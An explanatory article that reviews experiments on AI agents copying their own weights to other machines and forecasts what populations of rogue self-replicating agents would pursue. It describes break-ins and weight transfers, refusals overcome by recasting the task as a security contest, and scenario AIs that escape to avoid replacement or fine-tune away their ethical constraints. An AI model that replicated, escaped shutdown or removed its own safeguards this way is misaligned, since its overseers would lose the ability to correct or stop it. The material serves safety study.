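# What Self-Replicating AI Agents Would Pursue, and Which Goals Would Spread Most

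## What a self-replicating AI agent is and what can be copied today

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands, opening accounts and moving files, and to check the results and choose the next step. A self-replicating agent can set up a working copy of itself on another computer or account without a person carrying out the steps. Safety researchers often call this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* describes it as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. Ordinary computer worms, which are malicious programs that spread between machines unaided, have copied themselves for decades. A language model adds some ability to handle machines and obstacles that the worm's author didn't plan for.

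*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders cannot contain a self-replicating agent at a single point, because they have to disable every copy. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both once tied safety commitments to the ability to self-replicate. Anthropic first listed autonomous replication in its safety policy as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

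An AI agent consists of a model's weights and a scaffold. The weights are a file of learned numbers that makes up the model, and anyone with that file and the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and get text back. The scaffold is everything else that lets the model act as an agent, including software, prompts, memory files, and tools.

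A rogue agent is one that nobody can reliably correct or shut down, though it may still be following instructions. For example, if a criminal launches an agent to steal card numbers and then loses any means of recalling it, the agent is rogue even though it does exactly what the criminal asked. An agent that replicates is not necessarily rogue, since researchers can let one copy itself inside a sealed network and then switch the network off.

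The Rogue Replication Timeline, a modified version of the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts the growth of a population of rogue, self-replicating agents. The goals of such agents would depend first on what a copy inherits.

### Three sorts of goal, and where each one sits

Suppose someone launches an agent and instructs it to earn money through online freelance work and send the profits to a certain account. That instruction is the agent's assigned goal, and it is stored in the scaffold as a few lines of text.

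The agent also has learned goals, stored in its weights, which are whatever training made it tend to pursue, intended or not. If training rewarded work that passed automatic checks, the agent may tend to hand in work that passes checks but is otherwise poor. If training taught it to refuse fraud, it may turn down the best-paid jobs and earn its launcher less.

An agent also has instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The agent assigned to earn money needs computing time, so it has a reason to pay the bill. It would lose its income if its account were closed, so it has a reason to keep a spare. Nobody has to write these goals down or train them in, because any agent that can plan can work them out again from its assigned goal.

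The distinction is hard to apply to money, which is this agent's assigned goal but which an agent launched to spread a political message would also need for running costs. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers expect that a replicator could cover its own costs by selling its services on a freelancing site. If both agents did this, someone watching their freelance accounts could not tell them apart.

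### Three kinds of replicator

The most complete kind of replicator passes on an exact copy of its own weights, along with its scaffold and prompt, so the copy inherits both its learned and its assigned goals. Air and Volkov's group at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran such a chain across four machines. At each step the agent transferred its weights and scaffold, started the model on the new machine and forwarded the original prompt to it. If an agent assigned to earn money copied itself this way, its descendants would earn money for the same account and have the same learned restraints and flaws.

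In the Palisade runs, one learned tendency, refusing the task, was measured at successive steps of a chain of copies. Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first step. Its copies refused in none of 114 runs at the second step and in 327 of 421 at the third. The weights were the same throughout, but the targets changed, and the researchers varied the wording of the prompt across the campaign. So a tendency can pass to a copy intact and still appear only in some settings, which makes it harder to infer a population's goals from the behaviour of a few members.

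A model's weights are hard to carry to a new machine. The file for that model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and only a machine with suitable graphics processors can run it. A scaffold-only replicator avoids the problem by leaving the model where it is. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that copies only its identity and memory files to a new host and keeps using a model that someone else runs. The essay predicts that early versions will call the leading commercial models, then move to models of their own as open-weight ones improve, at which point this category merges with replicators that carry their own weights. Anthropic has a similar category, the "API-based replicator", which according to TechRadar steals people's credentials to use commercial AI services.

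When a money-earning agent copies only its scaffold, the copy gets the instruction, the notes and the passwords, so it keeps the assigned goal. Its learned goals come from the provider's model. When the provider replaces that model with a new version, the learned goals change at the same time in every copy that calls it. A population of these agents could therefore keep its assigned goal for years while its scruples change with each new version. The provider can also find the agents' accounts and close them.

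The last kind is a worm that uses a model to choose its steps. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), built one in an isolated laboratory network and withheld details that would help an imitator. A conventional worm exploits a fixed set of weaknesses, so patching them stops it. This one uses an open-weight model to fit its attack to each machine it targets. It runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so no provider can cut it off. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases and then copied itself in 88% of the successful exploits, using ready-made tools for the copying. Together, these rates imply that about 37% of full attacks succeeded. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website, cites the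 preprint as saying that in 15 runs on a network of 33 machines, the worm reached 20 machines on average and produced up to seven generations of copies.

Such a worm passes on mainly its author's program, so copies of a worm written to collect money will also collect money. The researchers split the model's work into small roles (one drafts a plan, another checks it, another acts), and each role gets only the tools and prompts it needs. This leaves the model few chances to act on its own tendencies, though probably some.

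The three kinds overlap somewhat, and a parent can be a different model from its offspring. In the two most-publicised results of 2026, the best-performing model installed a different model on the target.

### The first tests, 2024 and 2025

Researchers at Fudan University announced in December 2024 that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Llama succeeded in 50% of its ten trials and Qwen in 90%. The researchers supplied the scaffold and told the models to replicate. In one scenario, the model had to copy itself when it detected that a shutdown was coming, and in the other, it had to tell its copy to make another copy. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts, sometimes by killing other programs or rebooting the machine.

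Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval ranges from about 24% to 76% for five successes in ten trials, and from about 60% to 98% for nine, so the test cannot show with confidence which of the two models was better at replicating itself. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique that appeared a few weeks later, criticized gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies were running on a separate file system. In March 2025 the Fudan group reported 70% success for a smaller model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), which was again given access to the target at the start.

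In *RepliBench* (2025), the British team of Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested four components of self-replication separately: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new computers, and staying there. The team concluded that the models of the day posed no credible threat of self-replication but did well on many of the components. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, succeeded at least once in ten tries on more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 task families. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later ran the same suite on seven models and cautioned that success on every component would not guarantee success on the whole. For example, if each of ten steps works nine times in ten, all ten will work in only about a third of attempts.

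### Palisade's study of May 2026

Palisade tested the parts together. In each run, it gave the agent one prompt with instructions to break into a particular server, obtain login details and install a complete working model there. No person helped after that. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered questions.

The researchers did this with open-weight models, which copied themselves, and with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models could not copy themselves because the companies hold the weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

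| Model doing the work | Weights installed | Working copies, refusals left out | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
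| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

The well-known rise from 6% to 81% in under a year compares Claude Opus 4 with Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had only 36 runs, but the difference is not noise, because the 95% intervals (roughly 2% to 18% and 65% to 90%) are far apart. However, these percentages measure how often Claude installed Qwen, not how often it copied itself. The highest rate for a model copying itself was 33%, by Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

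Palisade's step-by-step counts show that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4 because it was better at moving a very large file and getting the software to run. Opus 4 got full control of the target in all 36 runs, since the researchers had made breaking in easy. But it moved the weights across in only eight runs, started the model in four and got answers from it in two.

The main objection to the study is that its test environments were too easy to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, called them "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, which cites The Guardian. He thought that the outcome might look far less scary in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring, and that sending 100 gigabytes across such a network for every newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous. Air and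 colleagues concede much of this. Each server had a single planted weakness, no defensive layers, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The prompt also named the target, whereas an agent at large would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the right processors. They suggest that this search is probably the main bottleneck. They disagree somewhat about the risk of detection, because large model transfers are routine wherever people do machine learning, and one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder.

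O'Reilly seems right about the break-in, because an agent's success rate against planted weaknesses predicts very little about whether it could break into a well-secured machine. His point applies less to the copying. Once the agent is inside, moving the file and starting the model is much the same job on a well-secured machine as on a poorly secured one.

In the chain tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets also changed, so the drop does not necessarily mean that copies degrade. In a stricter version, in which each copy had to launch its own successor, the rate was 2 in 32. At that rate, a copy needs about sixteen attempts on average to produce one successor. The four-machine chain, which used Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, completed all three steps in 2 hours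 and 41 minutes, with a different planted weakness at each step. The researchers then stopped it while the last copy was still working.

### Anthropic's experiments of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". Palisade's agents needed servers with expensive processors, but William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a replicator could run on household devices, which are cheap, numerous and poorly secured. They tested parts of such a replicator without building a complete one, and the parts are easy to confuse with one another.

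Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* has the clearest account of the set-up. In one experiment a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it managed this on eight of nine types, from hobbyist boards to server chips. In another the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. It ran, at 0.39 tokens per second. (A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is about 34,000 tokens in a full day.)

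The experiment on the full loop used an emulated network of eight nodes, each imitating an Android device. An agent started on one node and had to reach the others, transfer files and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It did not copy itself. At more than a terabyte, it was too large for the nodes and ran on a separate server throughout, installing Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model. The researchers had also left access to each node open. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* ("Anthropic warns"), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, they omitted the break-in on purpose because earlier work had already shown small models exploiting weaknesses. No other open-weight model in the test, including those small enough to run on the nodes, completed the sequence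 without GLM-5.2 directing it.

In the most interesting experiment for the inheritance of goals, each generation of Qwen3.5-9B passed on notes about what had worked and what had not, and the next generation read them before trying to set up a model on new hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, while the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* gives the improved rate as a range, 61% to 84%. The weights did not change, so the whole gain came from the notes. Digital Trends compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life. The experiment measured skill at one technical task and did not look at goals, but notes passed from parent to copy can also carry altered instructions.

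Anthropic also estimated how large a population of this kind might get. It based the estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under criminal control) that infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. If each copy needed 15 boxes, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 40 specialised AI chips, according to iXBT's account of the research. More than 3,000 copies would share the equivalent of one chip, so each would run very slowly. The number of copies pursuing a goal may therefore give almost no indication of the computing power behind it. Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of the speed and extent of the spread rough, according to an AFP report in South Africa's The Herald, because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet.

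Anthropic said small models will reach the level needed to self-replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, which Anthropic named as a possible later target.

Outside experts disagreed about how serious this is. Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that getting an AI model to run on cheap televisions is not in itself a major threat. According to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*, which relays his remarks in Romanian, he called the work technically interesting and its presentation somewhat exaggerated. Jessica Ji, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,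 thought the risk was possible and worth studying, but that its probability was unknown. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, told Engadget that the break-in was trivial and that calling the result self-replication is "somewhat of a misnomer". A classic worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, whereas a model split over 15 boxes puts only a part of itself on each. Bailey expects that a real AI botnet would install a small coordinating tool on each device and send it orders from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, a hijacked television would not inherit a goal of its own. The goal would belong to the group of devices that together run one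 model, or perhaps to the whole network, so the number of infected machines would not be the number of agents.

### Ability and choice

No self-sustaining AI replicator was publicly known outside a laboratory by the end of October 2026. In May, O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had made malware that carried a language model and copied itself in the wild. Anthropic stressed in its October post, according to 24 Chasa, that no fully autonomous self-replicating AI existed yet. Later that month, Bailey still described such models to Engadget as a future development. Agents have escaped from test environments, as OpenAI's did in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, but an escape falls far short of a self-sustaining population.

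The experiments did not test whether models would choose to replicate. Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability, whether a system can do it, and propensity, whether it tries to, and state that they measured capability. In the Fudan and Palisade tests, people told the models to replicate, and in Anthropic's, the researchers designed the task and started the agent on it. A success rate of 81% therefore measures how often a model completed an assigned task, not how often it would try to copy itself while working on something else. UK AISI has looked for spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues report that it saw none in its evaluations, while its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

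The only sign of preference in Palisade's data is that models sometimes refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. The Qwen models often objected that the task was unauthorised access, but the researchers could overcome this by describing the task as a security contest or a safety evaluation.

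## A four-way classification and other ways to sort the goals

Any account of what a population of self-replicating agents would pursue is still partly a guess. Alvin Ånestrand (2025) gave numerical guesses in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario he posted on the Alignment Forum on 30 May 2025. He imagined about 100,000 rogue AIs operating by November 2026, with 70% earning money, 20% engaged in cyberwarfare, 7% pursuing miscellaneous goals and 3% pursuing destructive ones.

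Ånestrand writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures. According to *Anticipating AI*, he co-founded a local AI safety group in Gothenburg in 2023 and then wrote a master's thesis on how goal-seeking behaviour emerges in learning systems. In *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, he planned to write one or two specific scenarios, wait a few months, see what came true and adjust his methods. The percentages are one person's guesses, stated precisely enough that events can contradict them.

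### The scenario behind the numbers

The parent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) overtake humans at all tasks during 2027. In January of that year, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection and use that base to pursue "whatever other goals it might have". The team's tests don't establish whether Agent-2 would want to do any of this.

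Ånestrand's version branches off in mid-2026. Early that year, a developer builds the first AI that can replicate itself over the cloud. The first wave of rogue AIs follows about six months later, when someone openly releases a capable enough model. Some people run the model with too few safeguards. Others deliberately send it out with a mission, an instruction to copy itself, and usually some cryptocurrency to start with. Governments can't eliminate all the copies without shutting down most data centres, so they go after the most harmful copies first. In the full version on his blog, Ånestrand supports the story with an "initiation forecast", which covers other ways the wave could start, and a "count forecast", which estimates the level at which the population would stop growing easily.

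### The four categories

The money earners would number about 70,000. They take any work that pays, legal or illegal. People and companies launch most of them, and these agents send some of their income to their launchers' anonymous accounts and spend most of it on more computing power. Others give nobody a share and earn money only to make more copies of themselves. Ånestrand argues that the category would be this large because human launchers give many of these agents starting funds and because an agent that concentrates on money can multiply more efficiently.

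About 20,000 agents would engage in cyberwarfare, which for Ånestrand includes propaganda, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. States would launch these agents, and he thinks they would appeal to militaries because they can hide their country of origin and will take risks that human operators would avoid. They would also raise some of their own funds, which would make them less dependent on military budgets. He attributes their second place to the state resources they start with.

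The 7,000 or so agents with miscellaneous goals have little in common. A launcher might tell an agent to help as many people as possible, spread a particular message, or manipulate people into doing something. Some launchers just tell their agents to do whatever they want. A few of these agents form relationships with humans and other AIs, or join AI-only online communities. Ånestrand doesn't say why he set their share at 7%.

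That leaves about 3,000 destructive agents. Curious people launch some of them to see what happens when they tell an AI to "end humanity", as someone did with an agent called ChaosGPT in 2023, and malicious people launch others. Some agents acquire destructive goals later, when someone jailbreaks them (gets around their safety training with a cleverly worded prompt) or when they fine-tune themselves (train their own weights a little further). In the scenario, some agents fine-tune themselves to remove their ethical constraints and accidentally develop harmful tendencies.

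The destructive agents attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports. Most of these attacks fail because the agents hack only about as well as human professionals, but they also attack less well-defended targets that human attackers usually leave alone, such as disaster relief operations. They offer to help terrorist groups but can't yet contribute much to weapons of mass destruction. Ånestrand says this category is small because most efforts to shut down rogue AIs focus on it, but that it never reaches zero because some agents always survive and agents from other categories keep joining it.

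Ånestrand suggested in a forum comment that terrorists might find it easier to use a widely available model, perhaps with minor fine-tuning, than to enlist a rogue one. That would be another reason to expect few destructive replicators. A group that wants to cause a particular kind of harm has no obvious need for an agent it can't control.

Ånestrand's reasons support the order of the categories better than they support the figures, since they would fit a split of 50/30/15/5 just as well. Even the order depends on a further assumption. A military can give an agent far more to start with than a hobbyist can, so starting resources alone might put cyberwarfare first. Money earners come first only if private launchers greatly outnumber state ones, or if working full-time for money more than makes up for a poorer start. Ånestrand roughly assumes the second when he says that money earners proliferate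 more efficiently, but he doesn't say how much more.

The exact split also mattered little to the plot. While planning the timeline, Ånestrand wrote in *What if Agent-4 Breaks Out?* (2025) that the rogue AIs of 2026 are "too dumb to be a major concern" and that most events stay the same as in *AI 2027* until a much more capable model escapes.

### What changes in 2027

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The United States responds by letting Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks autonomously, China launches more agents too, and the share of cyberwarfare agents rises from 20% to 25%.

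Agent-2's weights then leak within a month. Some of the military copies rent computing power from commercial cloud providers. One provider, or a rogue employee there, notices the unusual workload, extracts the weights and sells access on dark web marketplaces. Other people jailbreak a few copies and persuade them to hand over their weights. Agent-2 quickly replaces most of the existing rogue AIs. The rogue population reaches about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. When a reader asked about larger effects, Ånestrand replied that a model as large as Agent-2 needs too much computing power for the population to exceed a few million.

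He gives no new figures for the other three categories in early 2027. If they shrank in proportion, money earners would fall to about 66%, miscellaneous agents to 6.6% and destructive agents to 2.8%. Even within the story, cyberwarfare probably wouldn't still make up 25% when the population reached 1 million. The leak comes after the new military launches and lets anyone with enough hardware run Agent-2, which should bring in many more private launchers than state ones. If the share did hold, there would be 250,000 cyberwarfare agents, compared with 20,000 in November.

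Migration into the destructive category is also hard to count. Suppose an agent assigned to earn money keeps turning down profitable scams, so it fine-tunes itself to stop refusing and develops a general tendency to do harm. It still has the same assigned goal and sends its profits to the same account, but its learned goals have changed. It has migrated only if we sort agents by their tendencies rather than their instructions. Ånestrand doesn't specify which to use, and he gives no rate of migration.

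### Where the categories overlap

The categories "earning money" and "destructive goals" describe what an agent is trying to achieve, but "cyberwarfare" describes its methods and, in practice, who launched it. The same behaviour can therefore belong to two categories. Ånestrand lists attacks on critical infrastructure under cyberwarfare, and attacks on power grids, water plants and ports under destructive goals. He also counts propaganda as cyberwarfare but spreading a specific message as miscellaneous. The category depends on whether a state is behind the agent, and Ånestrand says states would use these agents partly to hide their involvement. An investigator who found an agent attacking a port would therefore often be unable to tell which category it belonged to.

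Mixing launchers and goals in one classification is useful because the launcher's identity is a fairly good guide to how much money and hardware an agent starts with. Those starting resources are one of Ånestrand's main reasons for the sizes of his two largest categories. Sorting by goals alone would have spread the state agents over several categories and lost that information. His classification works reasonably well as a list of who would launch replicators, but less well as a list of the replicators' goals.

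The more serious problem is that the largest category combines agents that pay an owner with agents that earn only to copy themselves. An agent that keeps all its profits can afford more copies than an otherwise identical agent that pays some to an owner. Ånestrand says that "most" of the money earners pay their launchers. Taken literally, this means that fewer than 35,000 of the 70,000 are independent, so agents that earn only to copy themselves could make up anywhere from a tiny fraction to almost 35% of the whole population. At the high end, they would outnumber cyberwarfare agents. The four shares don't show how common these agents are, which is probably the most important number in the forecast for predicting which goals would spread.

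It is also unclear whether the owner-paying agents count as rogue. Ånestrand includes them because nobody can control them any longer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines rogue agents in its "Rogue Replication Threat Model" as those that no human or human organisation controls, which sounds stricter. Whether an agent that pays its owner fits this definition depends on what "control" means.

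The doubt is greater for the cyberwarfare agents. A military that launches a weapon would normally want to be able to redirect it or call it off, and an agent that still takes such orders isn't rogue under either definition. Removing all 20,000 cyberwarfare agents would leave 80,000 agents, of which 87.5% would be money earners, 8.75% miscellaneous and 3.75% destructive.

### Goals that the categories leave out

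Some replicators would fit only under "miscellaneous", and some of those could matter a great deal. One example is Agent-4, the most important rogue AI in Ånestrand's story. In October 2027, Agent-4 realises that its developer, OpenBrain, is about to replace it with a safer model. It escapes, copies itself widely and starts building its successor, Agent-5, which later negotiates for territory in space. Agent-4 fits only under "miscellaneous" because nobody assigned it this project, and money, war and destruction are at most means to that end.

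A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the timeline thought Ånestrand had underestimated persuasion, and expected a notable fraction of early replicators to try to build power bases of human followers, including cults. Ånestrand agreed that some might, and compared this to the AI rights movement in his scenario. Gathering followers could be a final goal, but it could equally be a way for an agent trying to earn money to get free labour, or for a saboteur to get someone inside a building.

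The rights movement doesn't fit the classification well. In early 2027, several hundred thousand rogue AIs from all four categories devote resources to it. The miscellaneous and destructive categories together make up about a tenth of the population, or roughly 100,000 agents. Even if all of them joined, the movement would have to include a couple of hundred thousand money earners and cyberwarfare agents. It's hard to see why a military would assign its agents to campaign for AI rights. Evidently a goal can be common across the population without being any agent's main objective, and a count of main objectives won't include it.

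### Three other questions to sort by

The goals can also be sorted by who benefits if the agent succeeds, which might be the launcher, other people, or nobody. This separates the agents that pay an owner from the independent ones. It matters for policy because the police can look for a beneficiary, and a beneficiary has a reason to keep launching agents. On Ånestrand's figures, launchers benefit from between 55% and 90% of the agent population, made up of the 20% that serve states and the 35% to 70% that pay an owner. That range excludes the miscellaneous and destructive agents, some of which also do what their launchers want.

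It can be hard to tell who benefits from an agent's goal. David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, wrote in Fortune (2026) about a Chinese AI agent that had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in secret, with no explanation offered. Krueger doesn't describe it as a replicator. If it were one, it would belong in the money-earning category, but we still wouldn't know whether it was earning money for a person, for its own upkeep or for some other purpose.

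Another way to sort the goals is by whether copying is the agent's aim, a means to something else, or a side effect. Copying is the aim if the agent would keep doing it even when the copies were no longer useful for anything else. It is a means if the agent makes copies because they help it achieve another goal, for example by doing more work or by surviving when someone shuts down the original. It is a side effect if the copies serve none of the agent's goals, as might happen if a faulty backup program started running every backup it made.

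An AI's means are easy to confuse with its aims, as two of the earlier rogue-AI stories compared by Ånestrand illustrate. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy raises money for computing power through a cryptocurrency scheme and takes over a billion devices. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an escaped AI called ALICE runs scams, and characters speculate that it needs computing power to improve itself and wealth to influence the world. Anyone who classified these AIs by what they did in the first few days might well have put both among the money earners, although Clippy goes on to wipe out humanity.

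To tell whether an agent values something as an aim or only as a means, one has to see what it does when that thing stops being useful. If a copy costs more to run than it brings in, an agent that copies itself to earn money should stop, while one that values copying for its own sake would continue until its savings ran out. While copies are profitable, both agents make as many as they can and may look identical for months.

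The last way to sort the goals is by whether they can be finished. "Earn as much as possible" has no end point, while "steal this file" does. Some goals fall in between. An agent told to keep a banned website online never finishes, but it has little reason to make more copies of itself than the job needs.

Robert Wiblin, of the podcast 80,000 Hours, describes how a goal with an end point could lead a model to spread. Developers usually give a model a task and a limit on computing power. If the model starts unauthorised copies elsewhere, it gets extra resources and is more likely to complete the task and win the approval that training taught it to seek. Wiblin considers this the main reason models in mid-2026 might run rogue deployments. Such an agent isn't trying to make money or cause harm, and it has no use for the extra copies once the task is done.

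Finishing the task doesn't guarantee that the copies would disappear. Someone or something has to shut them down, and an agent whose instructions end at "complete the task" may have no reason to shut itself down. It might also keep running to check that the work is still in order. But these leftover agents would have no motive to make more copies, unlike agents that want as much money as possible.

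### Five agents, sorted both ways

The five invented agents below show how much the sorting depends on which question is asked. The freelancer is the money-earning agent from the opening section. The self-funder does the same work with no owner to pay. The two saboteurs have the same target, and each makes copies so that the attack can still go ahead if defenders find one copy. The helper spreads only because of the faulty backup program.

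| Agent | Ånestrand's category | Who benefits | Role of copying | Can the goal be finished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer: earns as much as it can and sends the profits to its launcher | Earning money | The launcher | Means | No |
| Self-funder: spends all its profits on more copies | Earning money | No person | Aim | No |
| State saboteur: a military launches it to black out one city for one night | Cyberwarfare | The state | Means | Yes |
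| Lone saboteur: a malicious individual launches it to black out the same city for one night | Destructive goals | Nobody, apart from satisfying the launcher | Means | Yes |
| Helper: gives free advice to as many people as possible, and a backup fault starts extra copies | Miscellaneous goals | The people it advises | Side effect | No |

The freelancer and the self-funder share a category, even though they differ in who benefits and in why they copy themselves, and so would behave differently over time. The two saboteurs would behave almost identically, since they differ only in who benefits, but they are in different categories.

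Changes in circumstances would affect these agents' spread differently, and knowing whether an agent is in the 70% or the 7% isn't enough to predict how. Once the blackout is over, neither saboteur has a reason to make another copy, whoever launched it. If computing power became so expensive that new copies lost money, the freelancer would stop making them, but the self-funder might not. The helper would stop spreading if someone fixed the backup program, even though its goal hadn't changed.

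The answers can also change while the agent stays the same. If the person who launched the freelancer dies and nobody else has the password to the account, the agent will keep paying into an account that no one can use. Like the self-funder, it then benefits nobody, but it copies itself more slowly than the self-funder because it still spends part of its income on those payments.

The three questions require information that is hard to get. Investigators who seized a copy of the freelancer could read the instruction and the account number in its scaffold, and the saboteurs' scaffolds would name the city. But if training had left an agent with a tendency to copy itself for its own sake, that tendency would be in the weights, where nobody can simply read it. Researchers also disagree about which goals training is likely to produce. The first two questions have three possible answers each and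 the last has two, so combining them gives 18 categories, and no one has the data to fill even the four that Ånestrand uses.

One response is to use fewer categories. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has published a model that divides AI labour into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. On its central path, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative. The model separates leakage, in which ordinary AI development accidentally produces uncooperative systems, from propagation, in which uncooperative behaviour spreads further. EleutherAI thinks nearly all of today's uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage, and it reports large uncertainty about the rates of both. Using two pools requires fewer guesses, but such a forecast doesn't separate self-funders from saboteurs.

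EleutherAI's 25% is an estimated share of labour, while Ånestrand's percentages are shares of running instances, some of which may be as slow as the copies on Anthropic's television boxes. If states gave their cyberwarfare agents good hardware and the money-earning agents ran on worse hardware that they rented or stole, the cyberwarfare agents could be 20% of the population and do well over half of its work.

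## Where the goals come from: the people who launch agents and the training behind them

A replicator gets its first assigned goal from whoever launches it and its learned goals from the training of the model it uses. Ånestrand's forecast attributes the goals of its three larger categories mainly to the people who launch the agents, and those of its destructive agents to both launchers and training.

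### Who launches agents, and what they start with

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, written when AI agents were still a novelty, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described who might launch them. He expected that any hacker would soon be able to write their own instructions for an openly released model, whether to make a little money, spread disinformation or attempt genocide. He also thought that militaries preparing for cyberwar and companies fighting over market share would, without intending to lose control, give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems perform better.

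A state can give an agent good hardware and expert help. Some criminals could match a state in the number of machines, since whoever ran the Kimwolf botnet had more than two million hijacked devices. A hobbyist starts with much less, but renting a processor for Qwen3.6-27B, the best self-copier in Palisade's tests, would cost only $24 to $48 for the first day. Because much of an agent's skill comes from its model, a hobbyist and a criminal who download the same weights have agents that are about equally good at breaking into servers, at least until the criminal adds better tools.

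According to Bengio, the wish to cause mass harm comes from anger over injustice, from hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or cults, and from sociopathy and psychosis. People who want to kill on that scale are rare, and they have usually lacked the means. He argues that a publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI would give them the means.

The usual example of a destructive launch is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps, and gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, posted about its plans on Twitter and did no known damage. The models of 2023 were too weak to do much else, so the case is evidence only about the people who launch agents. Assigning the goal took one line of text, and the user may have meant it as a joke or a demonstration.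 Because an agent launched as a joke gets the same instruction as one launched in earnest, the number of people who really want mass death is a poor guide to how many destructive agents people would launch.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

Some people have already launched agents with instructions to support themselves and reproduce. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies one such project, Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network opened to the public on 25 December 2024. Each agent first issues its own meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends almost entirely on attention. It then posts on X to attract buyers and uses the token's proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce. The software copies the parent's settings, changes a few at random (how often to post, for instance) and starts a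 child with the new settings. An agent that doesn't reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, destroys itself.

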